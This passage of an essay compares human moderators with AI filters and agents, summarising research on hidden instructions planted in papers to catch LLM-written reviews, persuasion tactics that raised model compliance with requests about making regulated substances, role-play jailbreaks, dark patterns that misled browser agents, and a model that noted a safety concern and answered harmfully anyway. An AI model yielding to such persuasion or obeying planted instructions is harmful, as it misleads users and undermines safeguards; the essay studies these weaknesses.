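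A person offers this protection only if they read the paper themselves. ICML, another machine-learning conference, set the same kind of trap for referees who had agreed not to use language models. Each paper contained a hidden instruction to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. In tests before the submission deadline, most models had followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

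Agarwal and colleagues think the method catches only the most careless referees, who paste a paper into a model and copy out its answer. Any of these referees could have told an instruction from a research finding, but they passed on the model's text, so the hidden instruction still shaped a review submitted under a person's name. A moderator who works from a model's summary of a post may be just as vulnerable.

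### Codes, irony and missing context

A moderator can read every word of a post and still miss its meaning. Suppose a hostile group starts using the name of a garden plant to refer to an ethnic minority. A post complaining that the plant is taking over the street now has a second meaning that its spelling and layout don't reveal. Group members understand it immediately, but a moderator who doesn't know the code would think the post is about gardening, and a filter whose training ended before the code appeared would classify it the same way.

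Local slang causes similar trouble, because a word can be harmless in one country and an insult in another. Irony may use familiar words, but the reviewer has to know something about the speaker to tell praise from mockery.

Users can also spread a message over several posts, none of which breaks a rule by itself. A person or filter that gets the posts one at a time will probably pass them all. A human moderator with enough time may be able to open the rest of the conversation, but a filter has only what the platform gives it, which in the Reddit study was a single comment.

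Human moderators therefore need local knowledge to understand coded content, and those in India often lacked it. A large language model has probably been trained on more slang, in more languages, than any of them has seen. But its training data won't include terms coined last month. Members of the community that uses those terms are better placed to understand them than either the model or an outside moderator.

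Hate speech labels vary with the people who assign them. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a study of reclaimed slurs, summarizes several comparisons. In one, amateur annotators labelled more text as hate speech than experts did, although both groups had been trained. In another, researchers trained models on the same texts with labels from different groups of people, and the models' performance differed according to the annotators' first language, age and education.

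Outsiders can thus pass coded insults that they don't recognize and wrongly flag slurs that members of a group use among themselves. Only the first mistake involves a trick, but if a platform tells its moderators to be more suspicious of unfamiliar language, they will miss fewer coded insults and wrongly flag more speech within groups.

Asking insiders doesn't always settle whether a post is hateful, either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* is based on the expectation that members of the same community will often disagree about posts containing slurs. It objects to comparisons that treat insiders as a single group, and concludes that automated moderation fails to capture the range of attitudes within a community. If well-informed insiders disagree about whether a post is hateful, they are disputing the rule rather than being fooled by a trick.

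Models can get close to informed human judgement on more ordinary posts. In *Safeguarding Decentralized Social Media* (2024), open language models applied communities' published rules to posts, and domain experts assessed the decisions. The experts judged how far the posts complied much as the models did, but they found some decisions too severe and noticed that the models had trouble with irony. Those models are now old, and the study doesn't establish how well a moderator from outside the community would have understood the ironic posts.

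### Commercial filters and implicit hate

Implicit hate speech expresses hostility without slurs or threats, for example through stereotypes or sarcasm. Some of it is coded, but much of it can be understood without special knowledge. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial filters on four datasets, with more than five million queries in 2024. The table compares Civil Comments, a dataset of mostly explicit hate speech, with the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of implicit hate speech by real users. Perspective is a filter from Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary.

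| Filter | Misses, explicit | False alarms | Misses, implicit | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% | 8% | 25% | 13% |
| Google | 2% | 58% | 22% | 50% |
| Microsoft | 28% | 20% | 42% | 32% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 17% | 53% | 9% |
| Perspective | 21% | 3% | 55% | 22% |

Every filter missed a larger share of the implicit hate speech. Google's missed the least, but only because it flagged so many posts, including half of the harmless ones in the implicit set.

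The differences between the columns don't measure the effect of the trick, because the two datasets contain different posts by different people. Nobody rewrote an explicit post in implicit form to see whether the filter's decision would change. Some of the gap may come from how people labelled each dataset.

A third dataset, ToxiGen, contains implicit hate speech that a language model partly wrote. Most of the filters did even worse on it, with Perspective missing 75%. The published miss rate for OpenAI's filter is 33%, but with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, its accuracy and false alarm rate imply that it missed about 54%.

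Perspective's result on ToxiGen is better explained by a very lenient cut-off than by an inability to detect implicit hate. It flagged only about 1% of the harmless texts. Hartmann and colleagues also calculated how often each filter would score a randomly chosen hateful text higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perspective would do so 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It detected much of the hostility but didn't score it high enough to flag it. A lower cut-off would catch some of the hateful texts it missed, but would also flag more harmless ones.

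The human judgments in this comparison come from the labels. For the overall results on ToxiGen and Civil Comments, Hartmann and colleagues kept only texts that all the annotators had labelled the same way. People had therefore already recognized every hateful text that the filters missed in these results.

But the same choice removed the texts people disagreed on. The audit also couldn't count a text as hate speech if none of the annotators knew its code, because they would have labelled it harmless. The audit is good evidence that filters miss hostility that most people can see. But we can't use it, or any dataset labelled by outsiders, to measure how often people miss a code.

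The filters failed partly because they relied on words that name a group. Google's filter flagged 385 of 400 ToxiGen texts about Jewish people, though half of the 400 were harmless. A filter that reacts to a group's name will flag people who defend the group and miss hostility that never names it, which fits the mistakes the audit found. Human annotators can make the same mistake, but those in this audit at least agreed on which texts were harmful and which were harmless.

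Several of the audited filters are older and simpler than a language model that reads a written policy, so I would treat these rates mainly as history. Newer results from Jian and colleagues suggest that abuse may be one of the easier areas for current models. On average, the seven leading models let through 62.5% of disguised abusive posts, compared with 91.7% of pornographic ones. However, those posts were disguised rather than merely implicit, and they had been through repeated attempts to get past the filter.

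### Altered images

With images, a disguise aimed at a machine might also work on people without their noticing. Researchers can change the pixels of a photograph so slightly that it looks almost the same, yet a vision model gives it a completely different label. Two controlled experiments found some overlap in how machines and people see these adversarial images, which for years had seemed to show that the two see in unrelated ways.

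Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, altered photographs to mislead a group of vision networks. They showed volunteers each photograph for less than a tenth of a second, covered it with a meaningless pattern, and asked them to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog. People made more mistakes on the altered photographs than on the originals. Turning the alteration upside down before adding it reduced the mistakes, so noise alone doesn't explain them.

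In some trials the photograph belonged to neither category, but the volunteers still had to choose one. They leaned towards the category that the alteration was meant to suggest.

With such a brief glimpse, people might have been guessing from partial information. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They showed people two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, although neither contained a cat. People picked the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

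The effect was reliable but small, with choices much closer to an even split than to full agreement. If the alteration determines a share q of the choices and people guess at random on the rest, they will pick the altered version at a rate of q + (1 − q)/2. A rate of 55% would then mean that the alteration determined one choice in ten and people guessed on the other nine.

Even that one choice in ten doesn't mean the person was fooled. Someone who picks one of two pictures of a vase as the more cat-like still knows that both show a vase, whereas a vision model that labels the picture a cat has misidentified it. Moderators decide what an image shows and can answer that it shows nothing of interest, so a slight preference in a forced choice would rarely change their decision.

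The experiment with brief viewing comes closer to showing real mistakes, since people did misidentify animals. But even a moderator who recognizes gore in two seconds has more than twenty times as long as those volunteers had. The vision networks were also older image classifiers, not the multimodal models that platforms can use now. The findings about people should stay valid longer than those about machines.

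### Which cases separate people from filters

Readable disguises, concealed instructions and altered images mostly fool only the filter, although the evidence that working moderators would do better is indirect in each case. Platforms can also address part of this gap without hiring anyone. Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a document with the text it recognizes in a picture of the page, so that anything concealed from people shows up as a mismatch. A filter that used such pictures might also pick up some of the visual cues that Yang and colleagues found missing, but it would still have to interpret them.

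Comparing what the filter and the moderator see doesn't help with coded language, because both may see exactly the same words without knowing the code. If a platform sends these posts to a person who doesn't know the code either, it will pay for a second review that misses the same meaning. It would do better to find someone from the community concerned, and to accept that another member of that community may disagree.

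## Persuasion, pressure and impersonation

Persuasion can work even on a reviewer who recognizes a violation, whereas disguise and code keep the reviewer from recognizing it. The person behind the content or request presents it openly and gives a reason to let it through, such as a deadline, a favour owed, a senior colleague's supposed approval or, in impersonation, a false identity.

Security specialists use the term "social engineering" for deceiving or pressuring a person into breaking a rule or giving access. Language models respond to some of the same tactics, but it is much less clear whether they give in more easily than people do, or for the same reasons.

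### The seven principles

The best-known list of persuasion tactics comes from Robert Cialdini, a social psychologist at Arizona State University. It has seven principles:

- Authority: people tend to follow experts and officials.
- Commitment: people who have agreed to something small are more likely to agree to something larger. Asking for the small thing first is known as the foot-in-the-door technique.
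- Liking: people prefer to help those they like, so praise and friendliness can pay off.
- Reciprocity: people feel obliged to return a favour.
- Scarcity: people put a higher value on things that are running out, including time.
- Social proof: people look to what others like them are doing.
- Unity: people are more lenient towards members of their own group or family.

Security researchers have adapted this list to describe attacks on people. A version covered in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* keeps authority and social proof unchanged but merges commitment with reciprocity.

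### Persuading three language models

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026), including Cialdini, tested whether the seven principles make models more likely to break their own rules. They asked GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for help with making six regulated substances. For each principle, they wrote one message that used it and a control message of similar length and tone that didn't. They ran each of the 252 combinations of model, substance, principle and message version 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

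Another language model graded each answer as a refusal, partial help or full instructions, and its grades agreed fairly well with those of two people. Overall, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3%. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, says these figures count conversations in which the model complied "in some capacity", so they probably include partial answers.

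The table shows the results by principle. The last column comes from *Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), an earlier experiment by mostly the same team on an older model, GPT-4o mini. That column covers only requests to insult the user.

| Principle | Complied, control | Complied, persuasion | Rise in points, 2026 | Rise in points, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment | 47% | 83% | 36 | 81 |
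| Unity | 23% | 45% | 22 | 45 |
| Social proof | 57% | 76% | 19 | 6 |
| Authority | 25% | 35% | 10 | 40 |
| Scarcity | 54% | 63% | 9 | 72 |
| Liking | 19% | 26% | 7 | 22 |
| Reciprocity | 24% | 31% | 7 | 11 |

Persuasion clearly had some effect in the 2026 study. Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the rises were statistically significant. The average rise was 16 points, but it would be about 12 without the commitment principle.

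The choice of control message affected compliance more than persuasion did. The researchers tested every control on the same three models with the same six substances, yet compliance ranged from 19% to 57%, a 38-point spread that is more than twice the average effect of persuasion. Some of the controls already made the request sound fairly ordinary, which may have been enough to get a model to comply without any of Cialdini's principles.

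The choice of substances also left a lot of room for persuasion to work. Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to choose substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but a model that never helps with a more dangerous request might still refuse it when it comes with a friendly message.

In the 2025 experiment of 28,000 conversations, which also included requests for help making a drug, overall compliance rose from 33% to 72%. We can't attribute the smaller rise in 2026 entirely to the newer models, because the requests also changed, from insults and one drug to six regulated substances. The smaller rise does suggest that newer models are harder to persuade, and Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards* reports it that way.

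The newer models sometimes recognized the tactics. One wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to flatter it. Meincke and his colleague Dan Shapiro told Dolan that compliance "plummets" when a model detects a tactic, and that they had to make the time pressure less conspicuous to avoid this. The 16-point rise is therefore closer to what a careful persuader can achieve than what a clumsy one would.

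### Persuading people

People also give in to these tactics, but the evidence comes from tasks very different from content moderation. In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californian housewives to let a team of men into their homes for two hours to list their household products. Among women who had not been contacted before, 22% agreed, compared with 53% of those who had answered a few questions about soap several days earlier.

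That result was unusually strong. Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, find an average correlation of roughly 0.1 to 0.2 between the foot-in-the-door technique and compliance. If about half of people comply overall, the technique raises compliance by 10 to 20 percentage points. The models' 36-point rise looks large by comparison, but agreeing to a survey has little in common with giving out instructions for making a drug.

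Some evidence on authority comes from hospitals. In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and his colleagues had an unknown "doctor" phone 22 nurses and order twice the maximum dose of an unfamiliar drug. The maximum was on the label, and the hospital's rules didn't allow orders by phone. Twenty-one of the nurses were about to give the drug when an observer stopped them. In 1977, Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson ran a similar experiment with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 were ready to give it.

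Both groups of nurses had a written rule and a caller who wanted them to break it, much like a moderator who gets a message from a supposed superior. The difference in results suggests that knowledge and a chance to ask someone protect people better than the rule itself. The moderators at FanBase could get a second opinion, but those in India, with about 19 seconds per item, mostly wouldn't have had time to.

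Platform staff have fallen for impersonation. In July 2020, callers pretending to be from Twitter's IT department got employees to give up their login details. The attackers then used the company's internal tools to take over the accounts of Barack Obama, Elon Musk and other well-known people.

Forged official requests have also worked. Companies normally want a court order or subpoena before they give user data to the police, but they make an exception if someone may be in immediate danger. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had handed over customers' addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses after receiving forged emergency requests. The staff handling them had good reason to hurry, because someone might have died while they carefully checked a real request.

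Cases like these show that the tactic can work but not how often, because nobody publishes the number of forgeries that staff rejected. Breach figures also leave out failed attempts. Omer and Pöhn (2026), in *An Analysis of the Impact of Psychological Factors and Techniques*, cite Verizon's finding that about 60% of security breaches in its 2025 report involved a "human element", a category that covers more than persuasion.

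Omer and Pöhn's own experiment does include failures, but it is small. They showed 12 people in Munich 25 fake messages and asked whether they would respond. The messages combined five motives with five formats, such as email, text message and phone call. Participants said they would respond to 40% of the messages that appealed to greed but only 13% of those that relied on authority. But each motive had only one scenario, so people may have found the Black Friday offer more believable than the finance chief's message about an urgent report.

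The format made a bigger difference. The participants would have responded to 53% of emails that addressed them by name and 48% of ordinary phishing emails, but only 7% of phone calls, even though each scenario had the same content in every format. Several said that a message like this should have come by email. People can use the way a message arrives as evidence about who sent it, but a language model can't unless its input includes that information.

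### Deceptive websites

Two recent studies tried the same manipulation on people and on language models. They used deceptive designs, or "dark patterns", which are website features that steer visitors into choices they didn't intend to make. Some, like a countdown timer or a claim that everyone is buying a product, rely on Cialdini's principles. Others hide something, such as a fee or a pre-ticked box. The models worked as agents, operating a web browser to carry out a task for a user.

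The first study found that agents were much easier to manipulate than people. Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, built 600 tasks on artificial websites and collected another 100 from saved copies of real ones. On the artificial sites, the deceptive designs worked on 200 human participants 31% of the time and on six agents between 60% and 79% of the time. On the real sites, the rates were 33% for people and between 55% and 71% for agents. The researchers had not told the participants about the designs. When they removed the designs from the artificial sites, neither people nor agents made the unwanted choice, so these percentages directly measure the trick effect.

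In the second study, people and agents avoided deceptive designs at about the same rate. For *SusBench*, Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2026) inserted these designs into 55 live shopping, travel and media websites and asked 29 people and five agents to carry out tasks there. The people avoided 67.5% of the designs, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Most participants thought the designs belonged to the websites.

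The two studies found almost identical results for people, so they disagree only about the agents. The choice of language model alone can't explain the disagreement, because three of the models appeared in both studies. The table shows how often the designs worked, using the results from the artificial sites for DECEPTICON.

| | People | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
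| DECEPTICON | 31% | 71% | 76% | 68% |
| SusBench | 33% | 32% | 36% | 34–38% |

Differences in the software that connects a model to the browser may explain part of the gap, but other differences must matter more. The most resistant agent in DECEPTICON used Browser Use, as did three of the agents in SusBench, and the designs still worked on that agent 60% of the time.

One of these is how the researchers made the designs. For the artificial sites, Cuvin and colleagues had an agent attempt each task and used the results to make the design harder to avoid. They did this only once per task, but it could still have favoured designs that work especially well on agents. This step can't explain the similar gap on the real websites, although a language model also helped to pick those designs.

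Claims of popularity worked on agents between 60% and 94% of the time in DECEPTICON, but only about 7% of the time in SusBench. The main reason for this gap may be the tasks. In SusBench, the agents had specific instructions, and the claim promoted something extra that they could decline. Some DECEPTICON tasks left the choice open, for example by asking for the "best" air fryer. If an agent has to decide which product is best, a claim that one of them is popular looks like relevant evidence.

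Cuvin and colleagues describe how this happened with a pop-up that urged visitors to buy a particular air fryer before it disappeared. With little room for reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as marketing and bought a different product. With much more room, it also closed the pop-up, but later treated the message as a possible clue to a worthwhile product and bought the air fryer. Across all the tasks, giving this model more room to reason raised the designs' success rate from 38% to 71%. OpenAI's o3 showed no such increase.

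Larger models also fell for more of the designs. Among four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen model, the share of designs that worked rose from 39% for the smallest to 74% for the largest. But the smallest model was probably too weak to get far enough to be manipulated in about half of its attempts, where it neither finished the task nor fell for the design. It completed only 12% of its tasks, compared with 39% for the largest.

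The equal scores in SusBench also call for caution. With only 29 people, most of them young and well educated, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also counted a visitor as fooled by hidden information if they never clicked to see an extra fee, though some people may not have cared about the fee.

Both people and agents in SusBench resisted open pressure much better than concealment. People avoided 85% of the designs that tried to shame them into accepting an offer and 91% of those that used fake popularity, but only 44% of those with a preselected option and 18% of those that hid information. Some participants said they closed pop-ups by reflex and hardly read them, a habit that protects against guilt-inducing messages but not against preselected options.

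People and agents also made different mistakes depending on what they could see. Agents given the page's code as well as a picture of it avoided more than 90% of pop-up advertisements, because the code revealed close buttons that were hard to spot. The two agents that saw only the picture avoided 66%, and people avoided 86%. Two of the agents that had the code did worst on advertisements that looked like ordinary buttons. In some cases, their software had marked the button but left out the small "Advertisement" label above it.

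These percentages are about shopping, so we can't use them to estimate how often a reviewer would give way. But the air fryer example has a parallel in moderation, where some rules are vague. A reviewer applying a rule against "trolling" may have to guess at a user's intentions, and may treat the user's own explanation as evidence. This is less of a risk with a rule against showing a particular symbol, because it leaves less room for argument.

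### Did models learn this from people?

Meincke and colleagues suggest that models give in to persuasion because they have learned to respond as people do. The models' training text contains many examples of people who defer to experts, return favours and go easy on relatives. Developers then train the models further on human ratings, which tend to reward polite and cooperative answers. The researchers call this behaviour "parahuman", but say they don't know for certain why persuasion works.

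Some evidence fits this explanation. Models from three companies all responded in the same direction, as we would expect if the cause is something they share, such as human text. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that a model is more likely to do something when told that a survey of people recommended it, but that a survey of AIs has no effect. If models were looking to others like themselves, the survey of AIs should matter. The result is easier to explain if they learned from human writing, which would contain far more examples in which people's opinions mattered.

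But people and language models may respond similarly for different reasons, and commitment is the clearest example. A person who has agreed to a small request may want to appear consistent. A language model predicts its next answer from text that includes its earlier ones, so it may just be continuing a pattern. Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, lists attacks that exploit this tendency under "demonstration", separately from those that exploit conflicting duties. Inserting an earlier answer that the model never gave could help distinguish the two explanations. If the model complied as often as it did after its own answer, its own commitment could hardly be the reason.

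The models' resistance to obvious tactics is also ambiguous. People often resist more when they notice someone manipulating them, and Meincke and Shapiro see the same thing in models. But developers train models to refuse known kinds of jailbreak, and that training might produce the same behaviour without anything like human annoyance.

The main study had no human participants, so it doesn't show whether people would have given in more or less often than the models. Adding them would be hard, since few people know how to make the substances. A fairer comparison would need a rule that both people and models could break, such as a confidentiality rule in a simulated office, and would give both the same messages and controls.

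Wording also affects the results too much for us to match the principles one by one with those that work on people. Scarcity had the second-largest effect in the 2025 experiment but one of the smallest in 2026. For one substance, a single appeal to family raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%, according to Knowledge at Wharton, while the average rise for unity appeals was 22 points. Meincke and colleagues warn against using their results to rank the principles.

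If models complied for the same reasons people do, a platform could use a century of social psychology to predict which tactics would fool its filters. Without better evidence that they do, it has to test each filter directly.

### Conflicting duties and time to think

Millière, a philosopher, argues that people are much better than language models at resisting this kind of manipulation. His argument starts with developers training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. These norms can conflict, because helping a user sometimes means causing harm. Many jailbreaks exploit the conflict by making the need for help seem urgent or worthy.

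A competent person can stop and think about such a conflict. Millière uses the philosopher W. D. Ross's distinction between a duty that holds unless something outweighs it and what someone ought to do, all things considered. A promise to meet a friend creates a duty of the first kind, but preventing a serious accident matters more. Someone who weighs the two will break the promise, even if their first impulse was to keep it.

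According to Millière, training rewards language models for helping in some situations and refusing in others, but doesn't teach them to weigh one norm against another. When a request triggers both tendencies, its wording determines which one the model follows. Developers can train a model to refuse a known jailbreak, but a new one may still make it comply.

Millière points out that some successful jailbreaks describe quite plausible situations, and that models can recognize an implausible story when asked about it. So a failure to see through absurd stories doesn't seem to fully explain why jailbreaks work. This fits the earlier evidence that models often judge a request harmful and answer it anyway. Millière also tried several jailbreaks on DeepSeek R1, a model that writes out its reasoning. In some cases, R1's reasoning included a safety concern, but the model then gave the harmful answer.

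Millière's argument is weakest on the human side because he doesn't test people and models on the same conflicts. He finds it hard to imagine people falling for these jailbreaks and describes senior officials with security training as "remarkably resilient", but he doesn't measure the resilience of either group. The nurses in 1966 were also trained professionals, and when they had to choose between obeying a doctor and protecting a patient, nearly all of them wrongly obeyed the doctor.

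Millière accepts that people can be fooled, and explains that time pressure, a heavy workload and emotional distress can all stop them from deliberating, so that they fall back on their first impulse. This answers the objection in principle, since deliberation can still protect people when they have the chance to use it. But for moderation the concession is a large one, because a moderator with 1,500 distressing items to review in a shift faces all three conditions at once.

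The case against models is also weaker than it was. R1 came out in early 2025. A few transcripts can show that a model is vulnerable, but not how often it fails. Millière himself sees promise in training models to reason about a written safety policy before they answer. More reasoning doesn't always help, as the Gemini air fryer example shows. But models that recognize a persuasion tactic and then refuse are doing at least part of what he says they can't.

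A user who pretends to be a doctor or a police officer may fool either a person or a model. A user can also tell a model to pretend to be someone else, such as a character with no rules, but this trick seems unlikely to work on human moderators. People can play a role without forgetting their job, so a moderator who read an instruction to act as a rule-free moderator would presumably keep applying the rules.

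### When someone can persuade a moderator

Most of these tactics require some way to reach the reviewer, and users have few ways to reach a moderator who is working through a queue. They usually don't know who will review a post or when. The foot-in-the-door technique requires two requests to the same person, which a user can't arrange if the platform assigns items at random. Reciprocity and liking are hard to exploit for similar reasons. Both are a greater risk for volunteer moderators, who may know the members of their community and exchange messages with them.

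An author can still use the post itself to argue that it should stay up, by saying that it is satire, that it is educational, or that the people in a video agreed to appear. Moderators can't ignore these claims, because they are sometimes true and the rules may make exceptions for them. But moderators may not be able to tell which ones are true. An author can also make a post look authoritative by imitating a news organization or a public body.

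People may also try to manipulate moderators through user reports, in this case to get acceptable content removed. Someone who wants a rival's post taken down can report it as dangerous and urgent. Many people can also report the same post, which might work as social proof if the moderator sees the number of reports.

Persuasion is easiest during an appeal, because the user may get to explain why the first decision was wrong. In the EU, the Digital Services Act doesn't allow platforms to decide these appeals by automated means alone, so a person has to be involved.

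Good writing alone might improve a user's chances. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarizes a 2023 study by Shin and Kim, who compared consumer complaints rewritten by ChatGPT with the human originals. The ChatGPT versions got a favourable outcome 42.9% of the time and the originals 36.4%. The study included only 20 rewritten complaints, and a complaint to a company isn't an appeal to a platform. A clearer explanation can also help a reviewer reach the right decision, so part of any advantage may be deserved.

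The closest evidence on moderation itself comes from disputes between customers and businesses. In *Power Echoes*, Li, Tu and colleagues (2026) used 100 real cases from Dianping, a Chinese review site that lets ordinary users vote on such disputes. They recruited 50 people who were familiar with such platforms, and half of them judged the cases without help. The researchers created different versions of each case by adding a cue to one side's statement, such as a threat or a reference to the rules, without changing the core facts. Each participant saw only one version of a case.

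Without added cues, the participants leaned slightly towards the business, though not quite to a statistically significant degree. Five of the ten cues moved them further in that direction. The effect size in the table is the average shift in support divided by how much the shift varied between cases. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium.

| Cue | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Threatening the other side | 0.46 |
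| Offering or asking for compensation | 0.38 |
| Adding length without substance | 0.27 |
| Using technical language | 0.24 |
| Citing a rule | 0.24 |

Only the first two are convincing by themselves. Li and colleagues tested ten cues, which makes it more likely that some would appear to work by chance. If the significance threshold were ten times stricter to allow for this, the other three would no longer be significant.

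Support moved towards the business even when the customer used the cues, by making a threat, asking for compensation or citing a rule. One participant said that a customer's threat was "more like emotional expressions", whereas a business's threat seemed normal or official. Another thought a business's offer of compensation was sincere, and a third thought a customer who asked for a discount was making an unreasonable demand.

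If moderators react the same way, pressure will work better for an organization than for an individual. A company may gain by citing the rules in its appeal, while an ordinary user who does so may come across as a troublemaker. Someone who wants to deceive a moderator would then do better to impersonate a company than to argue well as themselves. The study didn't test this directly, because the participants always knew which side was the business.

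The study also measured changes in support rather than mistakes. An offer of compensation might be a fair reason to think better of a business, and the researchers had no independent way of knowing who was right in each case. Like the users who vote on Dianping, the participants weren't professionals. They were volunteers who judged at their own pace, with a suggested limit of ten cases a day, so they had far more time to deliberate than most paid moderators.

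The other 25 participants saw a suggestion with each case, supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had written it based on the votes and reasons of Dianping's users. Participants who saw these suggestions leaned less towards the business in response to threats, compensation, technical language and length. But citing a rule had a larger effect than it did without suggestions, and so did adding a web link, even though the links led nowhere. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, because the paper prints the same test statistic for three different results. One participant said that links seemed more trustworthy "given the verification by AI".

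## Telling lies from truth

The people who judged the Dianping disputes had two accounts of the same events and no way to check either. Moderators face the same problem whenever a rule depends on facts outside the post. For example, an advertisement for a flat is a scam if the flat doesn't exist. A hotel review is fake if the reviewer never stayed there, even if every detail about the hotel is correct.

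Users also make claims about themselves and each other. Someone appealing against a ban may blame a hacker for posts they wrote themselves, and believing them leads to a miss. Someone with a grudge may report a neighbour for threats the neighbour never made, which leads to a false alarm if the report is believed.

A reviewer can understand every word of a claim and still not know whether it is true. Without other evidence, they have to judge from how the person tells it. Psychologists have tested this skill for decades and found that most people have very little of it.

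### How well people detect lies

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled studies in which 24,483 people without training or equipment judged whether strangers were lying. The participants were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognized 61% of the truths but only 47% of the lies.

People in these experiments recognized 61% of truths but only 47% of lies because of truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than they are. If half of the statements are true, people recognize b + g/2 of the truths and 1 − b + g/2 of the lies, where b is the share of all statements they call true and g is the share of truths they call true minus the share of lies they call true. Here b was about 57% and g about 8 percentage points, which gives 61% and 47%.

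Overall accuracy is the average of the share of truths and the share of lies that a person recognizes. It equals 50% + g/2, where g is the gap between the share of truths and the share of lies they believe, so truth bias cancels out. Someone with an 8-point gap but no truth bias would recognize 54% of the truths and 54% of the lies. They would miss fewer lies than someone with the same gap and a truth bias, but disbelieve more honest people.

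In studies where people caught more lies, they also tended to disbelieve more truths. Bond and DePaulo concluded that the studies differed mainly in how suspicious people were, not in how well they could tell lies from truths. A platform that tells its moderators to be more suspicious should therefore expect fewer misses and more false alarms, with little change in overall accuracy.

Hiring experienced people doesn't seem to help much. *The effect of statement type and repetition on deception detection* (Cash, Dianiska and Lane, 2019) reports, from the same analysis, that police officers, judges, psychiatrists and others who might be expected to have practice were right 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.3% for novices. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (Hartwig and Bond, 2011) also notes that individuals barely differ in their ability to detect lies.

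Moderators usually read a claim instead of watching someone make it, but this doesn't seem to make lies much harder to spot. People did about as well with written transcripts as with sound recordings or video with sound. They did worst with silent video, where they were right only 50.5% of the time. Many people wrongly think liars avoid eye contact, and moderators who see only the text can't rely on that cue.

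Practice helps liars, though. Cash and colleagues showed students videos of people describing or denying simple actions, such as bouncing a ball. The students were more likely to believe a statement, true or false, if the speaker had rehearsed it three times. A scammer who has sent the same story to hundreds of people has had far more practice.

### Levine's objections to the 54% figure

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher, explains truth bias with his truth-default theory, in which people passively believe what others tell them unless something makes them suspicious. This usually works well because most communication is honest, and people could hardly cooperate if they had to verify everything first. But a liar who gives no cause for suspicion will probably succeed.

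Levine (2019) also argues in *Five Reasons Why I Am Skeptical That Indirect or Unconscious Lie Detection* that researchers repeat the 54% figure too freely. It comes from experiments in which people decide on the spot from the speaker's behaviour, without evidence or knowledge of the speaker's motives. He thinks people do badly mainly because liars give off few reliable signs, so even a skilled judge has little to notice.

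He also objects that most of the experiments used equal numbers of truths and lies. If a share p of the statements is true, and people judge as they did in the laboratory, their accuracy will be 47 + 14p percent. They would be right about 60% of the time if 90% of the statements were true, but 48% of the time if 10% were. Two equally skilled moderators could therefore have quite different accuracy if one handles ordinary appeals and the other handles suspected scams. The moderator handling suspected scams would probably become more suspicious, though, which the formula doesn't account for.

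Outside the laboratory, people mostly discover lies through evidence. *In their own words* (Junger, Koning and colleagues, 2023) summarizes a survey in which people recalled a lie they had uncovered. Information from other people exposed 32% of the lies, and physical evidence exposed 18%. People caught only about 15% of the lies as they were being told, and took more than a week to discover almost 40%. The survey could not include lies that nobody discovered.

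*Overlooking the Obvious* (Bond, Howard and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which people who knew each speaker's incentive could separate lies from truths almost perfectly. But the researchers had designed an incentive that predicted lying. Motives are much less informative in moderation, because an honest seller and a scammer both want the sale, and a guilty user wants their account back as much as an innocent one.

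Platforms often have better evidence than motive, such as an account's age, its payment details and earlier complaints about it. Levine also reports that a few prolific liars tell most lies, which makes an account's history more useful than the style of any one message. The moderators in India had about 19 seconds per item, so they would have had little time to check any of this and were deciding on the spot, much like the people in the experiments.

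Specific knowledge of scams may help most in practice. Junger and colleagues surveyed 2,864 people in the Netherlands about fraud, including 958 who had encountered a fraud attempt without falling for it. Of these, 69% said they had recognized the fraud, and only 8% had looked for more information. People who mentioned knowledge of fraud were less likely to be victims, while those who mentioned other strategies were more likely to be.

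That comparison is weaker than it looks because the victims answered a different question. They said what might have prevented the fraud, and people who fell for a scam can't easily say they recognized it. Even so, teaching moderators how current scams work seems more promising than teaching them how liars write.

### What the laboratory figures imply for false reports

The laboratory rates also give a rough idea of what happens when moderators can't check a report. Suppose a platform receives 100 reports about private threats, 20 of them false, and its moderators believe 61% of the honest reports and 53% of the false ones. They will act on about 49 honest reports and 11 false ones. Their review lowers the share of false reports only from 20% to about 18%, and they dismiss about 31 honest reports.

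Many reports are much easier to judge because they point to a post that the moderator can read. The calculation applies only when the decision depends on the reporter's word, for example about something that happened in person or on another service.

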